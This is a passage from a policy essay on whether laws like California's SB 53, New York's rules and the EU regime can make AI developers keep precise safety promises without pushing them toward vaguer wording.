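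OpenAI has a separate governance framework for the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic weakened its pledge in a February 2026 rewrite. Both may be signs that companies are already becoming more careful about what they promise, but neither proves that fear of a fine caused the change. Anthropic gave competition as a reason, and the $1 million penalty seems too small to have determined the wording.

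But if a $1 million penalty is too small to make a company weaken its promises, it may also be too small to make the company keep them. A larger fine would improve compliance with precise promises, but it would also give companies more reason to avoid making them.

Precise promises were already rare when nobody could enforce them. OpenAI's confidence that risks are "sufficiently mitigated" and DeepMind's "appropriate mitigations" are hard to test, and OpenAI chose its wording before California passed SB 53. Readers lose little if liability makes a company delete a promise it never intended to keep, but they lose more if the company deletes a sincere promise for fear of an honest mistake. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces that fear for statements, but it does not cover a company's failure to follow its framework.

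Legislators can also limit how vague a company's framework may be. New York requires developers to describe safeguards "in detail", so its attorney general has an argument against a framework full of words like "appropriate", though no court has yet decided how much detail is enough. The EU's approach is more robust because a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks even if it has promised nothing. Vague wording might hurt a company there, since the company would have less evidence to show the Commission that it had done so.

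The objection is therefore strongest against laws that enforce only what a company has chosen to write, as California's mostly does. Governments can fix this by requiring some specific content, such as a named response at each biological threshold, while letting the company choose a response that suits its model. They would have to update the requirement as the models and the evidence change, and they may be slow to do so. AI executives who want specific duties for DNA suppliers would find it hard to argue that specific duties are impossible to write.
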